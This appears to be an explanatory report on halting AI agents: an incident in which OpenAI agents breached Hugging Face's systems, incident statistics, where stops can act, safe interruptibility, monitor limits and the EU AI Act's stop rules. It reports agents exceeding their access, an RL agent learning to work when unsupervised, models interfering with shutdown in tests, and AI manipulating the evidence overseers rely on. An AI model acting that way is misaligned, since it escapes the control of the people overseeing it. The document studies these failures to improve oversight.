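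Hugging Face ended the intrusion by closing the route the agents had used, removing them from its systems, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the compromised credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It could lock the agents out but could not switch them off, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. They had also got into other companies' systems. Similarly, a bank can refuse a faulty agent's instructions, but the agent may have an account elsewhere.

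OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a presentation OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Perez puts this discovery four days after Hugging Face stopped the agents. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July and later said that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping it check what the models had done.

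The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models and datasets, but on 16 July it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. A company can make a stolen credential useless by replacing it, but it cannot undo an intruder's reading of data, so that harm resembles a completed payment.

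### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez found no stop in about 80% of the AI incidents he studied, which suggests that Hugging Face's quick response was unusual. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, which listed 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400.

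For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight news reports. They classified the incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the companies responsible withdrew the system 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times, courts ordered one 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32, less than 3% of all incidents.

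The 80% includes incidents whose harm was over in a moment, so it isn't the failure rate of stop buttons. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry and killed its driver, and Perez counts that as "no stop". He would count a wrong instant payment the same way, even if the agent's owner switched it off a minute later. Agents stopped before they do any damage also rarely enter the database, because they rarely make the news.

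In 340 of the 972 incidents with no stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology.

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Helps a person decide | 34 | 25 |
| Agent acting with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

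Perez's definition of an agent includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, so 23 of the 30 cases in the last row involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The row's apparent result, that agents mainly lack a technical means of stopping, may therefore not hold for payment agents. When Perez sorted the same 632 incidents by type of harm, authority was missing in 128 of the economic cases and technology in only 11. A payment agent belongs in both the agent group and the economic group. The economic cases may be the better guide, because the technology for revoking a bank key already exists, but six software agents are too few to settle the question.

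Perez also found that somebody or something stopped agents in 32% of their incidents, compared with 18% for systems that were not agents. He cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that driverless cars need permits, which an agency can suspend, while payment agents generally have none.

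### How far to trust the two coders

Claude and Codex gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, 80% on what had stopped the system and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For what stopped the system, Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which means the two models' agreement was slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect. This kappa implies that $p_e$ was about 63%, which is high because both models answered "no stop" most of the time. For feasibility, kappa was only 0.32.

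Perez settled the two models' disagreements himself or by rules he had publicly registered beforehand. Where no other rule applied, he chose the answer that hurt his own argument. Choosing the opposite answer in those cases would raise the share of incidents with no stop from 80% to about 86%. Because two models can make the same mistake, Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed, picked mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

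The finding that legal authority was usually missing is less certain than the finding that stops were rare. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Claude's explanations mention this convention in 331 of the 506 cases coded as legal. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably detect such content would classify many of those cases as technical.

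Perez classed the system as resisting a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, though it may have been moving to a safer place to park. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic in unrelated conversations despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can stop an agent. The program that runs an agent and the model it calls usually sit on different companies' servers, so no single company controls all six.

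| Site of the halt | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The AI company | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The company using the agent | The program, which may retry or take another route |
| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
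| The model's servers | The AI company | The program, with requests already on their way |
| The processors under those servers | The chip maker or a regulator | The program and the services it uses |
| The power supply | The data centre or electricity company | Everything outside the building |

The Hugging Face case added a seventh site, the channel the agents used to communicate. Cutting it would have made it harder for the agents to work together but left them all running. Similarly, if five payment agents share a list of invoices, removing their access to it would keep them from passing work to one another, but each agent would continue to run.

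A halt at the model can affect a great many people. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July.

Suppose a company had been paying its suppliers with an agent that used Fable 5. Somebody who had never heard of the agent would have stopped it, possibly halfway through a list of invoices. The company's own program would have kept running and might have retried its requests for days. If the developers had set the program to switch to another model whenever the first was unavailable, it would have kept paying invoices with a model nobody had tested for the job. A company therefore needs to decide in advance what its program should do when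 the model is unavailable. For payments, the sensible default is probably to send no new payments and alert a person.

To allow a halt at the processors, researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their authorisation. This might suit a dangerous model, but it is far too broad for one agent that has misread an invoice, since the same processors may be serving thousands of other customers. Cutting the power has the same drawback and may also damage the logs of what the agent did.

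### One pending transfer

Suppose a company's agent instructs the bank on Wednesday to send €20,000 to a supplier on Friday. An hour later, a manager realises the account number came from a forged invoice. The agent has three more invoices waiting. The table shows what each of the six halts would achieve, with the three that cut off the model in one row.

| What somebody halts | The three waiting invoices | Friday's transfer |
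|---|---|---|
| The model's output, its servers or its processors | The program may pay any that the model has already approved | Goes ahead unless someone cancels it |
| The interface to the bank | The agent cannot pay them through that interface | Goes ahead; cancelling it requires a separate login |
| The program's server | They stay unpaid unless a copy starts elsewhere | Goes ahead; staff may not know about it |
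| The power to the program's server | They stay unpaid unless a copy starts elsewhere | Goes ahead; damaged logs may hide it |

None of the six halts stops the transfer, because the bank already holds it. Perez calls effects that an agent has already produced outside its own environment the "blind spot of stop". Only the bank, which is not one of the six sites, can still stop this payment. Under the EU's default rules, the company can cancel the transfer until the end of Thursday.

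The order of the steps matters more than which single site is chosen. The manager should first have the bank block the agent's key, then cancel Friday's transfer through her own login. Next, somebody should copy the program's records to a place the agent cannot reach and compare them with the bank's list of scheduled payments, in case the agent scheduled other transfers. They should shut down the program's server only after that. They can leave the model's servers alone.

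If the program instead kept the payment on its own calendar and planned to instruct the bank on Friday, shutting down its server would stop the €20,000 as well, provided no copy of the program was running elsewhere. That is a reason to keep future payments in the program rather than at the bank. The disadvantage is that a crash on Thursday night would also stop every genuine payment due on Friday.

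Companies have to cooperate to combine several halts in the right order. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and policies and found none that provides for such cooperation.

### When an agent learns from being stopped

All six halts act on the agent from outside. Another approach is to build an agent that accepts interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) studies this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The paper calls a program safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change what it eventually learns to do when left uninterrupted.

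An invented example shows how an interruption can teach the wrong lesson. An agent pays a batch of invoices either in the morning, for a reward of 10, or at night, for a reward of 8 because the fees are higher. Supervisors work only in the morning. They halt 40% of the morning batches halfway through, and a halted batch earns nothing. The agent's average reward in the morning is therefore

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

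Since 8 is more than 6, the agent learns to pay at night, when nobody is watching. It has learned only that morning batches tend to earn less, and has no concept of supervision or wish to avoid it.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent calculates the value of starting a batch. One standard method, called Sarsa, uses what actually happened next. Sometimes that was a forced stop, so Sarsa values a morning start at 6. Q-learning, the method used by the agents that all redeemed in the fund simulation, uses the best action available at the next step:

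$$\text{value of starting} = \max(\text{finish}, \text{stop}) = \max(10, 0) = 10$$

Q-learning therefore still ranks the morning higher. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, although a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires the agent to keep trying its options. If the supervisors halted every morning batch, the agent would never learn that finishing one is worth 10.

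Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers only part of what today's agents do. An agent built on a language model usually does not learn from each payment, so a halt leaves the model unchanged. The halt can still affect the agent if the program saves a note about it and the model reads the note later. Bias from interruptions could also enter during training, because AI companies train many of their models with reinforcement learning. If they gave an interrupted task a score of zero, the model might learn to favour tasks that people interrupt less. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that reads about its stop mechanism and works out a way around it.

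Perez describes a later proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000 points, the agent gains by disobeying to complete a task worth 1,001, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold. The designer has to rank the command above every other goal instead of weighing it against them. Benavoli and colleagues add that this works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". For example, an agent that obeys a shutdown command after buying shares but before hedging them leaves the firm with an unhedged position.

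Some models have also interfered with shutdown in artificial tests, though nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

### An agent that stopped for the wrong person

An agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges. It had judged who he was mainly from the name and the tone of the conversation, without checking further.

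If an agent pays a company's staff, the same trick could stop the payroll on the last day of the month and delete files that might be the only record of who had already been paid. The stranger could then demand payment for returning control.

Perez concludes that somebody has to verify who sent a stop command and check that the sender is authorized to order that particular stop. Both checks should happen outside the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it or disable the mechanism that carries the command out.

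However, authentication takes time. If an employee needed 20 seconds to find her phone and enter a code, the agent in the earlier example, which pays out €10,000 a second, would send another €200,000. To avoid this kind of delay, escalators have a stop button that anyone can press, and their operators accept some pranks as a result.

One compromise is to set different requirements for the three things the stranger obtained. Pausing new payments does limited harm if somebody can check the pause within a few minutes, so a company could let any employee who is already logged in do it. Deleting records and transferring control are not part of an emergency stop, and should require at least two people whose identity the company has verified. Resuming payments should also require a check, or the stranger could switch a faulty agent back on.

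The compromise works less well for a trading agent, because even a short pause could leave a position unhedged. The company might instead let any employee raise an alarm but allow only the trader in charge or the risk team to stop the agent, much as Californian refineries separate the power to recommend a shutdown from the power to order one.

### Warning a few steps ahead

In Perez's reading of the research, agents in realistic settings more often go wrong through a series of reasonable-looking steps than through outright resistance. For example, an agent might receive an e-mail from a supplier about a late payment, open the payments file to check, copy the relevant rows into its reply, include two other suppliers' bank details by mistake, and send the message. Only the last step does any damage, and a rule applied to each step separately might allow all the earlier ones.

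Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori tested a monitor for this kind of drift in *SafetyDrift* (2026). According to Perez, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and gave an average warning of 3.7 steps. If each of the agent's steps takes two seconds, that is about seven seconds, which is enough time for an automatic stop that takes two seconds but not for a person who needs 30 seconds to decide. Some violations presumably come with less warning.

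Such a monitor can have a high catch rate and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day, ten of which would end in a violation, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would catch nine or ten violations but also raise about 200 false alarms. If every alarm stopped the agent for a five-minute human review, the reviews would take more than 17 hours. It would be better to hold only the task that triggered the alarm, and stop the whole agent if several alarms came close together.

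The monitor also has to track what the agent actually does. Perez warns that an AI system can manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. A payment monitor should therefore read the bank's records and the gateway's log rather than the agent's description of its actions.

### Putting the stop outside the agent

More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on AI safety that grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its ten principles for managing agents include interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Least privilege supports interruptibility because an agent with fewer credentials is easier to cut off.

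The contributors also concluded that no single actor can make an agent safe, because developers, companies that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility. They found that some practices for managing agents are fairly mature, but those for groups of agents working together still need research. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI were such a group.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave more concrete advice about where to place the stop, Gulf News reported. Among Perez's six sites, the Centre's emergency controls would act on the interfaces and on the link between the program and the model's servers. Neither measure depends on the agent's cooperation, and a company can apply both without shutting down a model that other customers are using.

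Restricting a payment agent's network access must not also cut off the person who cancels its payments. A company could test this at a quiet time by scheduling a €1 transfer, cutting off the agent's access and checking whether that person can still cancel the transfer.

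## The EU AI Act's stop requirement applied to payment and trading agents

The EU AI Act requires some AI systems to have a stop mechanism, but most agents that pay or trade appear to fall outside that requirement. Article 14, on human oversight, applies it only to high-risk systems, the categories that the Act regulates most strictly. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state.

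*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. One agent it describes ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. If the same agent were used in the EU, Article 14 would not require it to have a stop button, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use.

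### Which financial agents are high-risk

*High-Risk AI in Financial Services* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. Or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III. Those product laws do not normally cover payment and trading software, so whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III.

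Annex III names eight areas, such as education and policing, and lists particular uses within each. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. It does not include carrying out payments or trading securities. Three of its entries come close to finance:

- evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) or giving them a credit score, except to detect fraud
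- assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance
- deciding on behalf of a public authority who receives essential benefits

These entries concern decisions about people, and any movement of money is incidental. For example, an agent that sets health insurance premiums is high-risk, but the European Commission excludes systems that handle health insurance claims from the insurance entry. A fault in a claims agent could leave thousands of patients waiting for money, yet Article 14 would not require it to have a stop mechanism.

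Some software vendors claim that trading agents are high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's text does not fit well with the arguments they could make, that trading is an essential service or that financial markets are critical infrastructure.

The credit entry concerns access to essential services, but the European Commission's draft excludes buying shares and trading on margin (trading with money borrowed against securities). The law firm Skadden reads the draft the same way in its *AI Act Update* (2026). Even an AI system that only decides how much margin credit a private investor gets is outside the entry.

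An agent that pays bills would not be high-risk under this entry, even though the European Commission counts payment services as essential. The entry covers AI that judges whether somebody is creditworthy enough to have a service. A system that evaluates a customer's finances before giving her an overdraft would therefore be high-risk, but an agent that uses the overdraft to pay her electricity bill makes no such judgement.

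Annex III's critical infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. It leaves out banks and exchanges, which are covered by a separate EU law on the resilience of critical organisations. The European Commission's list of digital infrastructure includes cloud services and data centres, but not payment systems or trading venues. The AI must also be a safety component, which the Commission interprets as one that directly protects against physical harm or damage. A fire alarm system in a cloud provider's data centre qualifies, but a trading agent that loses money causes no physical damage.

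The guidelines are still a draft and would not bind the courts, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Annex III never mentions trading, so the case against the vendors does not depend on the guidelines alone.

A bank can't take a credit agent out of the high-risk category by having an employee approve its decisions. According to the European Commission, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if they profile people, which a credit agent almost certainly does. An AI company that advertises a general-purpose agent for lending may not avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to DLA Piper (2026).

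### When the rules start to apply

The stop requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the compliance date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in products covered by Annex I must now comply from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission wanted to tie the start date to the readiness of standards and other support. Lawmakers set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

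Systems already in use, other than those intended for public authorities, will be exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. A bank that puts a credit agent into service in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the stop that Article 14 requires. Replacing the agent's language model would presumably be a significant change, but rewording its instructions is harder to classify. For credit scoring, the European Commission points to existing banking rules on material changes to a bank's internal credit models. Those rules do not settle what to do when an outside AI company updates a model without telling the bank.

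### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The provider must deliver the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, notice faults and avoid trusting it too readily. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output under paragraph 4(d) and to stop the system under paragraph 4(e). These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a low-volume system needs only a simple stop procedure, such as a phone call to someone who can disconnect it.

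The Act's reference to reversing a system's output probably covers an agent's decision but not the payment that follows. The Act's definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. Suppose an agent decides to lend a customer €2,000 and the bank sends the money. If the output is only the decision, an employee could reverse it by changing the record from "approved" to "refused", while the €2,000 stayed in the customer's account. If the output also includes the transfer, the provider would have to guarantee the return of a payment that may already be irrevocable. The narrower reading is more plausible because no provider could guarantee that.

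The "safe state" wording has a similar problem. Article 14 refers to the system coming to a halt in a safe state, and a program that has stopped running arguably meets that description whatever condition it leaves its payments and trades in. Hermann Kopetz's point that the car has to be safe, not the computer controlling it, also applies here.

The safe state is better read as one that is safe for the people affected by the system. Paragraph 2 gives the aim of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a halt that leaves people exposed to those risks would defeat the article's purpose. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, uses a smart insulin pump as one of its examples. An engineer who checked only whether the pump had stopped would miss the danger to a patient who still needed insulin.

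This reading also limits Article 14's use in finance, because the aim in paragraph 2 does not include protecting a company's money. A bank could reduce its own losses by freezing every credit line, but this would harm a customer who needed the credit for rent or medicine, and might be the most dangerous state available for her.

Recital 73, part of the explanatory text that introduces the Act, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. A spending cap enforced by a separate gateway would qualify. Recitals do not create duties of their own, but they help courts interpret the articles. Recital 73 gives a provider good grounds for treating a cap as part of human oversight, even though no person acts when the cap takes effect.

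Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. These plans are the closest the Act comes to an automatic stop, but the word "may" lets providers make their systems robust by other means.

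### What the provider writes down and when the bank must stop

Providers must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use they give customers. They must also keep technical documentation that includes an assessment of which measures the system needs. In practice, a definition of the safe state would have to appear in these documents. For example, a provider might usefully tell a bank that the stop button blocks changes to credit limits within two seconds, keeps the previous limits available and does not cancel loans already paid out. The Act does not expressly require that much detail.

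As the deployer, the bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 26(5), it must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. A malfunction that only costs the bank money would not trigger this duty. The engineering association VDE describes the duty more broadly, as suspending use "if risks or malfunction arise".

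Article 26(5) does not mention a safe state either. A bank could comply by no longer using the system, even if nobody took over the decisions its customers were waiting for.

Financial institutions that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules. This exemption refers only to monitoring, so banks should probably assume that they must still suspend a dangerous system. But the two duties are in the same subparagraph, and a bank might argue that its ordinary governance rules replace both.

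### Three agents

A few changes to an agent's job can determine whether Article 14 covers it. The table applies the Act to an agent that pays a company's invoices, one that trades for an investment firm, and one that sets consumers' credit limits and pays out the money they borrow. Article 14 does not cover the first two, so their entries for "reverse" and "safe state" show what the terms could mean if a company adopted them voluntarily.

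| Agent | Does Article 14 bind? | What "reverse" could mean | What "safe state" could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices | No | Cancel a payment while that is still possible, or ask for a refund | The agent cannot pay, the company knows the status of every payment, and a person can pay urgent bills |
| Trades securities | No, but RTS 6 applies | Cancel an unexecuted order, or make the opposite trade | Exposure stays within a limit set beforehand, and somebody manages it |
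| Sets and pays out consumer credit | Yes, from December 2027 | Restore the earlier credit limit | Customers can still borrow up to their earlier limits while staff check the agent's decisions |

The invoice agent stays outside the Act's high-risk rules even if some suppliers are self-employed people, because paying them doesn't involve assessing their creditworthiness. That could change if the company also asked the agent to decide which private customers may pay in instalments. The company could then become the agent's provider under the Act, and take on the duties of Article 14, because it gave a general-purpose agent a high-risk use. A finance manager might easily make that change without telling the legal department.

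A company can still ask for an Article 14 stop in its contract with the agent's supplier. The European Commission notes that operators of critical infrastructure may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements whether or not they have to. A company buying an invoice agent could do the same, but its contract should specify what happens to pending payments, because Article 14's wording does not cover that.

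The trading agent is outside Annex III whether it trades with the firm's own money or its customers'. The relevant rules are in RTS 6, which requires investment firms to be able to cancel unexecuted orders. A firm may therefore have a legal duty to stop its agent's orders quickly but no duty under the AI Act to leave the agent in a safe state.

The credit agent is high-risk because it evaluates whether people can repay. The European Commission's draft counts extending a credit line or raising a credit card limit as an essential service. A bank that develops the agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. If the bank buys the agent from a software company, that company must build in the stop, and the bank must assign people who can use the stop.

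The stop requirement does not cover an agent that sets credit lines only for companies, because it does not evaluate natural persons. The European Commission takes the same view when a company's owner guarantees the loan. The requirement also does not cover a consumer's own agent that draws on an existing credit line, because the bank has already decided how much the consumer may borrow.

It is less clear whether the part that pays out the money belongs to the high-risk system. The European Commission would treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose and materially influence a decision about a person, but it would leave out procedural parts that are genuinely separable. A simple program that transfers whatever a customer requests within her limit could qualify. The stop button required by Article 14 might then stop the agent from changing limits while the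 program continued to pay out loans. Continued payouts would help customers if the limits were correct, but could do harm if the agent had just raised them by mistake.

### A stop in a consumer credit system

Suppose a bank's credit agent reviews two customers a second and normally changes the credit limit in 4% of reviews. After a software update, one column of the income data shifts down one row, so the agent judges each customer by somebody else's income. An hour later, it has reviewed 7,200 people and set about 3,600 limits too low and 3,600 too high, by €2,000 on average.

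An alarm on total lending limits would miss this fault because the errors roughly cancel out. An alarm on the number of changes would work much better. The bank would expect about four changes in the first 100 reviews, which take 50 seconds, but the agent changes nearly all 100 limits. If the alarm stopped the agent then, about 100 customers would have a wrong limit instead of 7,200.

If nobody notices for an hour, the bank has to choose what the customers can do after the stop:

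| After the stop | Customers whose limits are too low | Customers whose limits are too high |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new limits | They cannot borrow what they could borrow yesterday | They can borrow more than they may be able to repay |
| Block all borrowing | They cannot borrow at all | They cannot borrow more, even within their old limits |
| Restore the old limits | They can borrow as before | They can borrow as before but still owe any extra money they took |

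Restoring the old limits looks like the best default. This requires the system to keep a copy of each customer's previous limit where the agent cannot overwrite it. Otherwise, the information needed to undo the errors would already be lost by the time the agent is stopped.

Even then, the bank cannot reverse everything. If 5% of the customers with inflated limits borrowed an extra €2,000 before the stop, 180 people owe another €360,000. Demanding it back at once could harm customers who have already spent it. The bank could instead let them repay in normal instalments and waive any fee for being over the limit. It would also need a rule for any payouts still being processed, such as completing loans that fit the customer's old limit and holding the others until somebody has checked them.

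This arrangement cannot last indefinitely, because some of the old limits will be out of date. A customer may have lost her job since the previous review, for example. At ten minutes per case, checking all 7,200 would take 1,200 hours, or eight working days for 20 employees working seven and a half hours a day. The bank would need to be able to keep the old limits for at least that long, while other staff handle new applications.

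### What the Act leaves open

The credit agent is the clearest of the three cases, and the bank would still have to decide most of this for itself.

| Question | What the Act provides | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| What is a safe state? | The system must be able to halt in one | Who has to be safe, and what may stay open |
| How much time is allowed? | No figure for the stop | How many seconds or minutes are too long |
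| What happens to in-flight actions? | No specific rule | Whether to complete, hold or cancel them |
| Who must press? | The deployer assigns competent people with authority | Which of them must act, and when |
| On what evidence? | The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to suspect a risk | Whether one alarm is enough |
| Who may restart the system? | No specific rule after a stop | Which checks must come first |

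Perez raises several of the same questions about Article 14, and also asks how to handle a system that evades the stop and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Accountability matters a good deal in a bank, where the people assigned to oversight may all have the authority to stop the credit agent, and each may assume that a colleague is about to do it.

The evidence is also less clear than it looks in the example. A jump in the number of changed limits doesn't prove that the agent is wrong, because the bank may have deliberately tightened its lending standards that morning. Discrimination is even harder to detect, because staff may have to compare hundreds of similar applicants to tell a biased agent from a run of weak applications. If the Act required strong proof before a suspension, customers would suffer harm while staff collected it, but the bank would often suspend a working system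 if one odd figure were enough.

A bank could split its response into two steps. A single alarm would stop the agent from making further changes, which would cause little disruption if the old limits remain available. The bank would withdraw the whole system only after a person found some evidence of harm. The Act allows this approach but does not call for it.

The lack of a restart rule is surprising because restarting is often the riskier step. If the bank's engineers fixed the shifted column but left the wrong limits in the database, the agent could start again from those limits. Perez observes that rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit a structured reopening, and contrasts them with how Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model. The company first trained a filter to block the method the government had cited for getting around the model's safeguards, then brought access back in stages.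 A bank could likewise restart its agent on 100 customers and have staff check the results before letting it review everybody.

Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They argue that it assumes an AI system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release. For example, the credit agent's provider might test the stop button while the agent only recommends limits, and the bank might later connect the agent to the payout system. Pressing the button would then leave loan payouts in progress, a situation that could not arise during the test.

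### The draft European standard on human oversight

The Act leaves most technical detail to European standards. Providers do not have to follow them, but if a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal), authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. They can still challenge a system that follows the standard.

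CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. It was originally going to share one with logging and transparency. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft's English version in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a public enquiry in Germany that ran until 7 October.

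The draft takes up several of the questions that the Act leaves open. Its table of contents, also published by DIN, includes these headings:

- "Reaction timeframe", under risk management
- "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention"
- "Overload and conflict"
- separate clauses on how to disregard, override and reverse an output
- "Safe state transition"

The clause on infeasibility matters most for agents that work at machine speed, because it covers cases where a person may be unable to intervene in time. Another part of the draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. For the credit agent, a provider might combine an automatic limit on the number of changes with a daily review by staff, since having someone watch two decisions a second would achieve very little.

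The draft has a separate but short clause on the safe state. It starts on page 23, and the next topic, biometric identification, starts on page 24. No heading mentions restarting or in-flight actions, though the clauses on reversal and the safe state might cover them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary of the standard's scope, describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify whether a bank's customers should keep their old credit limits after a stop.

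Because the standards were late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure. If national members support a draft in the public enquiry, the two bodies can publish it without the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. For example, if a consumer group asked for a rule on loans still being processed, the first edition could omit it even if everyone agreed it was sensible. The faster procedure still seems reasonable, since providers need standards to work with before December 2027.

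### Should the Act define a safe state?

A good argument for the open wording is that Article 14 covers insulin pumps, software that ranks job applicants and systems that score borrowers, and no single safe state would suit all of them. Requiring every system to cut its power would be dangerous for the pump, and requiring every system to restore its previous settings would make little sense for a tool that ranks applicants once. Technology also changes faster than legislation. EU product law therefore commonly sets the goal and leaves the engineering to standards, which experts can revise more easily. The three stop categories for machines, for example, came from a standards body.

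The comparison with machines also shows the weakness of the argument. EU machinery law covers thousands of very different products, yet sets general rules for an emergency stop, much like those in ISO 13850. Lawmakers did not need to know how a particular lathe worked to write those rules. They could have added similar ones to Article 14 without tying it to any technology.

Standards are also the wrong place to make some of the missing decisions. Engineers can say how to test whether a stop takes effect in two seconds, but whether a bank or its customers should bear the cost while a credit system is down is a political question. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. A software company would benefit from a definition of "safe state" that its product already meets, such as the program having stopped.

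A delay in the standard would not postpone the duty. If the final version is not ready by December 2027, providers of credit agents will have to interpret "safe state" themselves, and authorities in different countries may disagree with their interpretations.

The most useful change would be a modest one: the Act could keep its open wording but require each provider to state in the instructions for use what keeps running after a stop, how long that condition stays acceptable, and what staff must check before a restart. The provider of an insulin pump and the provider of a credit agent would give very different answers, but a buyer could compare the answers for competing products. Banks can already ask for this information before they sign a contract.

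## Shutdown duties in other laws, bills and financial guidance

Outside the EU, few AI laws require anyone to be able to stop a running system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate policies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of these provide for stopping an AI system that is already running: Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the EU AI Act and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. None of the forty defines a safe state or sets the order in which to shut a system down.

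The other four of the seven have little to do with payments. Two sets of Chinese rules let regulators suspend generative AI services and chatbots that imitate people. The chatbot rules also usefully require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. A newer Korean law lets a minister order an AI company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

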